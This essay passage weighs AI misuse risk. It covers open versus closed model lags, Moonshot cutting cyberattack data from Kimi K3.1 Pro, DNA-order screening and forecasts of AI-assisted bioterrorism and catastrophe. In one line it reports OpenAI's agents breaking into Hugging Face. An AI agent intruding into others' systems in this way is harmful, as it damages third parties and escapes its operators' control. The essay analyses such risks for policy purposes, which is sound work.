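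As long as closed models stay six months ahead, defenders with access to them get six months' warning of each new capability. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so defenders could have longer if companies gave them access before the public. The lag between closed and open models has lasted for several generations, so it doesn't fit Kapoor and Narayanan's comparison of nonproliferation to a dam that will eventually break. The comparison would fit a breakthrough that suddenly made powerful models cheap to train, which they consider a serious danger.

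### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Companies can also try to slow the spread of dangerous abilities without keeping their models closed. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training, saying it didn't want to push the limits of what freely available models could do. In a 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor list a similar technique as an example of nonproliferation, in which a model is made to "forget" abilities that have both good and bad uses.

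Constantin reports how several versions and models did on Moonshot's own test of attacking real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. The released model can still do more than twice as many of the tasks as its predecessor, probably because hacking draws on general coding skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. DeepSeek's model is the best free one on this test, and an attacker can use it instead.

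Even so, Moonshot achieved its stated aim. If it had left the material in, the highest score among these open-weight models would have been 90.5% rather than 85.7%. The resulting delay is small and would last only until another company released a better model. Leaving the material out would help much more if DeepSeek and the other leading developers did the same. Someone with enough hacking data could also train the missing skills back in, though nobody seems to have published how hard that would be.

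Kimi K3.1 Pro is therefore decent evidence for Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that nonproliferation erodes. It is poor evidence that nonproliferation has to be oppressive, since Moonshot made the cuts to its own product. The cuts did hurt defenders, who also use open-weight models. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in.

### How far the defences have got

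DNA-order screening should be one of the easier defences to build, because relatively few companies make DNA to order. Many already check their orders voluntarily, but not very reliably. In a test MIT researchers published in 2024, 36 of 38 companies shipped pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. That year, the White House announced that federally funded researchers would have to buy from companies that screen. In May 2025, a presidential order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the policy, and they missed the deadline. In 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan still listed better screening as something to do.

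Patching is getting faster, but so is the discovery of new flaws. According to Anthropic's figures, between May 22 and November 2 maintainers of open-source software patched 532 of the flaws it had reported, or just over three a day. At that rate, patching the remaining 4,458 would take nearly four years, even if Anthropic never reported another. A three-month delay would give maintainers time to patch about 7% of them, though some of the reports are probably mistaken and maintainers would presumably fix the worst flaws first. A delay would therefore accomplish much more if somebody also paid for more people to write and install patches.

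Public money for defence has been scarce. In 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission offered schools and libraries $200 million for cybersecurity and received requests for $3.7 billion. In September 2025 the federal government stopped funding the main centre through which state and local governments share warnings about attacks. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage, and lists underfunded maintenance and recovery among decades-old problems. OpenAI would benefit if governments followed its recommendation to give defenders more advanced AI, but Kapoor and Narayanan, who don't sell AI models, also complain about funding. They call governments' efforts on resilience underwhelming. Their example of recent progress is a letter in which members of Congress urged the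 government to coordinate better on cyber risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor blame this partly on the nature of resilience, which needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies and private organisations. The US government isn't good at this, and a president can restrict an AI company much more easily. The explanation is plausible, but it weakens their reassurance. They describe "AI is normal technology" as both a prediction and a prescription for how to treat AI. If governments don't follow the prescription, the prediction that society will cope becomes harder to believe.

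So far, society has coped reasonably well with hackers who can download strong models. Nathan Lambert, who defends open-weight models, wrote in early October that the world would have been more or less fine if Claude Mythos had been open-weight in April. GLM-5.3, which had reached about the same level (slightly lower on Mantell and Stewart's index), had been available for over a month, and he saw little evidence of much harm. "Black October" followed, with a surge of critical flaws in widely used software and more reports of hacking. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by his argument but admitted that he was nervous and that "fine" might be the wrong word. He expected an expensive period of repair, and noted that the chaos had mostly affected companies running large digital products.

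It is hard to tell whether defenders are winning. People can start fixing a flaw once it is disclosed, so many new disclosures can be a sign that defenders are working hard. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the specialists who respond to attacks were strained. Lambert took this as a sign that the system was working, but it might also mean that there are too few specialists. Schools and small hospitals will be the real test of whether defences are ready, because they can't hire many specialists and usually install fixes last.

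### Whether governments have to choose

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor told policymakers to reject nonproliferation, with limited exceptions, arguing that it makes society less resilient. They were more accommodating in their 2026 reply, which says that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run and that voluntary testing before release could give defenders more time. They also consider export controls on chips a modest intervention on which reasonable people can disagree.

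Many resilience measures don't require anyone to settle the argument about nonproliferation. In their joint Asterisk article, Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* forecasters agreed, despite their very different expectations, that AI companies should have to disclose their safety measures and that independent auditors should test the companies' models during and after training. They also agreed that whistleblowers and outside researchers should have legal protection, and that governments should hire technical experts and help coordinate when somebody other than an AI company has to put a defence in place. Both sides also want AI to spread through the economy, partly so that defenders learn to use it, but neither wants it to control critical systems by itself.

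The article's list doesn't include licences for powerful models or limits on open weights, and on these measures the two policies do conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor count open releases as building resilience, because they increase competition and give more defenders access to AI. They admit that this would make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they recommend pursuing such measures cautiously. An open release also gives attackers a model that nobody can monitor or recall. Mozilla reports that Washington debated banning open weights in 2026 and decided against it. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews for cyber risk cover certain closed models but not open ones.

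A temporary restriction can avoid some of this conflict by giving defenders a capability, or a warning about it, before everyone else. Microsoft researchers did this after finding that AI could redesign toxins so that DNA-screening software missed them. They warned the software's makers, helped them improve it, and published the result in October 2025, after the fix was available. Publishing immediately would have given attackers time to exploit the weakness before it was fixed, and secrecy alone would have left it for someone else to find. The updated software still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work.

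The same approach could work for hacking if governments paid schools and hospitals to prepare during the delay. Kapoor and Narayanan expect governments that don't do this to eventually resort to harsher and less effective restrictions. After a serious attack, banning a model would be easier than rebuilding the computer systems of several thousand hospitals.

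## Whether low catastrophe estimates survive once misuse is counted

How much governments should spend preparing for AI-assisted attacks depends partly on how likely the worst attacks are. Skeptics rarely estimate this probability numerically, so most available estimates come from other people.

### What the critics have said about probability

LeCun comes closest to putting the risk of catastrophe at zero. He has said he is not worried "at all" about human extinction, which suggests he thinks it has a tiny probability, but this doesn't cover smaller disasters. His only comment on bioweapons and hacking has been that people overstate the dangers.

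Marcus suggested a figure of 1% on Twitter in 2023, but in his post on AI risk he called it just a thought experiment. He wrote of the chance that terrorists with LLMs would cause a catastrophe, "We have no earthly idea", and then, "But it's not 0%." These remarks do address misuse, but they are consistent with almost any estimate above zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to give a number for existential risk, and they have a detailed argument for refusing.

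### Why Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the numbers

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) argues that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a probability unless somebody can explain where the probability came from. It considers three kinds of explanation and argues that all three fail for AI.

Human extinction caused by AI has no good reference class, meaning a set of similar past events that a forecaster could count, as an insurer does when pricing a driver's policy. People have suggested the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, but neither helps much in estimating whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

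A forecaster could also rely on a theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the risk from giant asteroids. They can do this because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how the energy of an impact relates to its frequency. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

That leaves personal judgement, but even a good track record gives us little reason to trust a forecaster's estimates of tiny probabilities. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and a second does the same except that she never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that she was the worse forecaster.

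They also point to how much forecasters disagree. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, held a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade each other about risks to humanity. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters said practically zero. Ezra Karger, one of the institute's researchers, concedes part of the point. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he says "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

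This is a good argument against treating 3% as a measurement, but it doesn't show that the risk is low. A reader pointed out in the comments that uncertainty cuts both ways. Narayanan and Kapoor say in the same essay that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is hard to know if nobody can estimate that risk. They reply in a footnote that the burden of proof is on whoever wants the restrictions. That seems a fair rule for deciding whether to ban something, but it can't settle how worried someone should be.

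### Whether the argument applies to misuse

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument to existential risk. Misuse has at least a partial reference class, because people have used biological weapons before. Examples include Aum Shinrikyo's failed biological attacks, the anthrax letters, and Rhodesia's chemical and biological weapons programme, which killed hundreds of people in the 1970s. Natural pandemics give some idea of how many people a contagious virus could kill.

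No terrorist has yet deliberately started an epidemic, and we can't extrapolate from anthrax letters to pandemics as astronomers do from small asteroid impacts to large ones. A large asteroid is much like a small one with more energy, but making and releasing a contagious virus takes different skills from making and releasing anthrax.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tries to get around this by breaking an attack into parts and estimating each one separately. His model covers people who act alone or in groups of up to five, and it counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. It multiplies six quantities, and he rates the evidence for each:

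| Quantity | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People with the education and money to attempt an attack | High |
| Share who could make the virus in a laboratory | Low |
| Share who could also get materials and avoid detection | Medium |
| Share who would attempt it in a given year | Low |
| Chance that a released virus causes an epidemic | Low |
| Deaths if it does | High |

Reference classes work well for two of the six estimates, because we can count biology graduates and historians have records of epidemics going back to 1600. For the chance that a released virus spreads, Righetti relies mostly on private conversations with experts, who disagree.

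He estimates that about 89,000 people could engineer a known virus today. He puts the chance that one of them releases a virus at about 1% a year, and the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic at about 20%. His simulations give an overall risk of 0.15% a year. He then imagines an AI that can coach people through laboratory work and help them plan an attack. If it raised the share of science graduates who could make influenza virus from 1% to 11%, about 981,000 people would be capable of an attack and the risk would rise to 1.0% a year.

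The number of capable people rises elevenfold in this scenario, but the risk rises only sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people aren't biologists with doctorates, and Righetti assumes they are less likely to attempt an attack. If he is wrong about who becomes a bioterrorist, the increase could be considerably larger or smaller.

His estimates are very uncertain, with 90% ranges of 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI coach and 0.15% to 13% with it. The ratio between the two estimates is probably more reliable than either estimate alone, because some of the same unknowns affect both. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave somewhat lower medians, 0.1% and 0.6%.

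The 1.0% also applies only if a trial shows that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make influenza virus. The Active Site trial found no such gain, so the figure is not a forecast for today. But the model leaves out governments, larger terrorist groups and anthrax, so Righetti thinks it may be better to treat his results as a lower bound on the total biological risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about reference classes is much weaker for misuse than for extinction, but their objection about track records is just as strong. It applies to any probability well below 1%, because we can't use a record of accurate election forecasts to check whether 0.15% a year should be 0.015%. Estimates like Righetti's are useful for seeing which assumptions matter and roughly how much AI might change the risk, but they aren't precise enough to justify a drastic policy by themselves. Narayanan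 and Kapoor accept weaker justifications for policies with lower stakes, which presumably include requiring DNA companies to screen their customers.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then asked how the answer would change if AI reached various levels of ability. Here are the median experts' answers:

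| Situation | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI and mandatory DNA screening | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' results were similar, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The safeguards in the last row are demanding. AI companies would have to prevent jailbreaks and keep the weights of their best models closed, and major economies would have to make DNA companies screen both customers and orders. Governments have done neither so far. Even the baseline isn't purely a risk of misuse, because "human-caused" also covers accidental leaks from laboratories.

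Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The estimate of a 1.5% annual risk may not apply now, because people who expected this to take until the 2030s may have imagined that an AI able to do it by early 2026 would also be extraordinary in other ways. Passing the test became less alarming when it turned out that a model could do so without being much help to beginners in a laboratory.

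A later survey supports this interpretation. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the Active Site trial. AI had already passed the virology test by then, yet the median forecast for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still only 0.3%, not 1.5%. (This survey also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, which should have made the figure slightly higher.)

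The forecasters had expected AI to help beginners a lot. Their median forecast was that 12% of those with only the internet would complete the three main tasks, about twice the actual rate, and that 27% of those with AI would, about five times the actual rate. The superforecasters were the most accurate, with median forecasts of 8% and 16%, and the virologists were the least accurate, with 30% and 40%.

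Three months later, after learning the results, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of a major outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately, ten of them superforecasters, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

These revisions are modest, which seems appropriate for a single trial of beginners. The forecasters said their median forecast would rise to 0.7% if a repeat with newer models found that 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without, and to 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. They expected only 7% of people with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

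Forecasters underestimated how soon AI models would pass the virology test and overestimated how much models would help in a laboratory. They also disagree widely. Before the trial results, a quarter of Parry and colleagues' respondents put the risk of a major outbreak at 0.005% or less, while another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high.

### Surveys that count other kinds of misuse

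Estimates that include hacking and war are higher, partly because they use lower thresholds for what counts as a catastrophe. In a late 2025 survey reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave an average 21% chance that the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks would lead to catastrophe by 2030. The average fell to 12% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions.

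A "catastrophe" in this survey could be a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to something intangible such as democracy, so these figures may be less alarming than they sound next to a 0.3% annual risk of an epidemic. A cyberattack ten times as costly as NotPetya would reach the $100 billion threshold, which is equivalent to only about 10,000 deaths at about $10 million per death. We can't tell how much of the 21% comes from attacks like that and how much from attacks that kill a million people.

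The respondents may also have overestimated small probabilities. They gave 18 of the survey's 24 risks a probability of at least 10%. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one AI catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85%. The survey's report warns against combining the numbers like this, because the risks are probably correlated, but even the individual estimates seem high. The report also notes that forecasting tournaments, which used a much higher threshold of 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for the same period.

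A more informal estimate comes from one member of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024), who thought there was a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years. The forecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause a million deaths with superintelligence, and a 20% chance without it, for example through misuse or wars fought with AI. The overall chance is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20%, or 40%. Ruling out superintelligence would therefore only halve this forecaster's estimate. These are one person's rough guesses, though, and the 20% covers more than misuse.

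Survey questions about extinction usually don't specify who would be responsible for it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for AI causing human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. The question covered misuse and misalignment together. When the paper's own survey put a very similar question to attendees of a public event on the subject at Harvard, the median was about 50%, so estimates evidently depend a great deal on who is asked.

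### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried experts

The best evidence on how skeptics divide the risk comes from a Forecasting Research Institute project in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on the project, which brought together 11 people skeptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Over eight weeks, the typical skeptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and arguing, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

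The skeptics and the concerned group hardly persuaded each other. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or almost no world economy.

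Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters and the other two were experts in relevant fields, so we shouldn't attribute their numbers to LeCun, Marcus, Narayanan or Kapoor. The typical skeptic in the project thought there was a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and most people wouldn't call that doubting AI. The skeptics' final catastrophe estimates ranged from 0.0001% to 2%.

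An appendix breaks the risk down by cause. These are the median forecasts for 2100:

| Outcome | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction without anyone intending it | 0.01% | 3% |
| World population falls by more than half, without extinction | 1% | 5% |
| Most people are miserable, mainly because others misuse AI | 4% | 2% |
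| Most people are miserable because of AI, without anyone intending it | 2.5% | 1% |
| At least one of these | 7.6% | 35% |

Misuse makes up about half of the extinction risk estimated by the skeptics and only about 3% of that estimated by the concerned group, though these shares are approximate because medians of separate questions don't have to add up. The skeptics thought people were more likely than AI to cause extinction on purpose, while the concerned group thought AI was 24 times as likely as people to do so. The skeptics were also more worried than the concerned group about people using AI to make life miserable, for example through a worldwide surveillance state.

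These skeptics therefore did take misuse into account. They put the chance of at least one of the severe outcomes by 2100 at 7.6%, more than 60 times their estimate for existential catastrophe. Their median estimate for at least one such outcome over the next thousand years was 30%, not far below the concerned group's 40%. But we can learn little from this agreement about misuse in the near future, because the skeptics thought most of the danger would come after 2100.

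### How many epidemics would have to be existential

The epidemic forecasts came two years after the skeptics' 0.12% estimate and allow a rough check of whether such a low number is consistent with what we now know about misuse. The two forecasts came from different groups, but the comparison is reasonable because most of the skeptics were superforecasters, and superforecasters in the biological study gave answers similar to the experts'.

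Suppose advanced AI raises the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people from 0.3% to 1.5%, and that the risk stays at that level from 2027 to 2100. Over those 74 years, we should expect 74 × 0.012, or about 0.89, additional epidemics. If a fraction *q* of them become existential catastrophes, they add about 0.89*q* to the existential risk. For the total existential risk to stay below 0.12%, *q* has to be less than 0.0012 / 0.89, or about 1 in 740.

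With the safeguards, AI raises the annual risk only from 0.3% to 0.4%. We should then expect about 0.074 additional epidemics, of which up to about 1 in 60 could be existential. The table also includes Righetti's model and a stricter test based on the skeptics' 0.03% estimate for extinction through misuse.

| Estimate | Extra epidemics by 2100 | Limit for 0.12% | Limit for 0.03% |
|---|---|---|---|
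| Williams and colleagues, without safeguards | 0.89 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Righetti | 0.63 | 1 in 520 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Williams and colleagues, with safeguards | 0.07 | 1 in 60 | 1 in 250 |

The calculation makes several questionable assumptions. A forecast for 2028 may be badly wrong about 2080, when both AI and vaccines will be very different. Some of the additional epidemics could be accidents. Righetti counts epidemics that kill as few as 10,000 people, so a smaller share of his epidemics would be existential. The limits for 0.12% assign the whole estimate to epidemics and leave nothing for misaligned AI or any other danger, so the true limits should be stricter. And if the later survey is right that passing the virology test changed very little, AI adds much less than 1.2 points a year and the limits should be looser.

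Even 1 in 740 may be easy to satisfy, because it is very hard for an epidemic to kill everyone. Covid-19 caused about 20 million excess deaths, roughly 0.25% of humanity. Killing 8 billion people would mean 80,000 times as many deaths as the 100,000 threshold, or nearly five tenfold increases. Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold increase in deaths makes an epidemic five times rarer. Then about 1 in 2,700 would kill everyone, and the skeptics' estimate would survive. If each increase made an epidemic only three times rarer, about 1 in 220 would kill everyone, and the estimate would be too low. The break-even point is where each increase makes an epidemic a little under four times rarer.

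Historical deaths from epidemics roughly follow a rule of this kind, but it may well fail at the extreme, because some people live in isolated places, others would be immune, and survivors would change their behaviour. The experts in the survey that Righetti used thought human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths were far less likely than the historical pattern implies. The main reason for pessimism is that an attacker who wanted to kill everyone might choose the deadliest virus available, or release several at once.

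The 2022 tournament provides another check. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the median superforecaster gave a 0.8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 0.01% chance that one would cause extinction. If we take the ratio at face value, about 1 in 80 epidemics that killed at least a tenth of humanity would go on to kill everyone. The 0.12% estimate then survives if fewer than about 1 in 9 of the additional epidemics kill at least a tenth of humanity. That seems likely, since covid-19 killed far less than a tenth. The stricter 0.03% would require fewer than about 1 in 37, which is less certain but still plausible.

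Skeptics can count misuse and still give a very low probability of existential catastrophe, even if they think AI could help terrorists. They need only believe that almost every epidemic leaves most people alive, as every recorded epidemic has.

### What happens at a lower threshold

The same reasoning doesn't help someone who thinks AI is very unlikely to contribute to an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. If the annual risk is a constant *r*, the chance of at least one such epidemic from 2027 through 2100 is 1 − (1 − *r*)^74.

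| Source of the annual risk | Annual risk | At least one by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate forecasters, after the Active Site trial | 0.1% | 7% |
| All forecasters, after the trial | 0.2% | 14% |
| Experts' baseline in 2025 | 0.3% | 20% |
| Experts, with AI assistance and safeguards | 0.4% | 26% |
| Experts, if AI matches top virologists | 1.5% | 67% |

These totals include laboratory accidents and attacks without AI, so AI accounts for only part of each. It would account for about four fifths of the total in the last row, but might account for very little in the first, since 0.1% is lower than the experts' baseline in 2025.

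But if a skeptic also puts the chance of AI causing an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths by 2100 at just 0.12%, AI can add no more than about 0.0016 percentage points to the risk each year. Even if the most accurate forecasters are right about the total yearly risk, AI would have to account for less than one sixtieth of it for the next 74 years. It is hard to see what would justify such confidence, since the Active Site trial was too small and its models are too old. With the experts' figures, AI adds about a 7% chance of at least one such epidemic by 2100 with the safeguards in place and about 59% without them.

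Some disasters would fall between these two thresholds, killing hundreds of millions or billions of people but leaving enough survivors to rebuild. The skeptics in the 2023 project gave a 1% chance that AI, or people using it, would kill more than half of humanity by 2100 without causing extinction. That is eight times their estimate for existential catastrophe, and most of them probably wouldn't have called it reassuring. One wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity were both "too damn high", so governments should respond to them in the same way.
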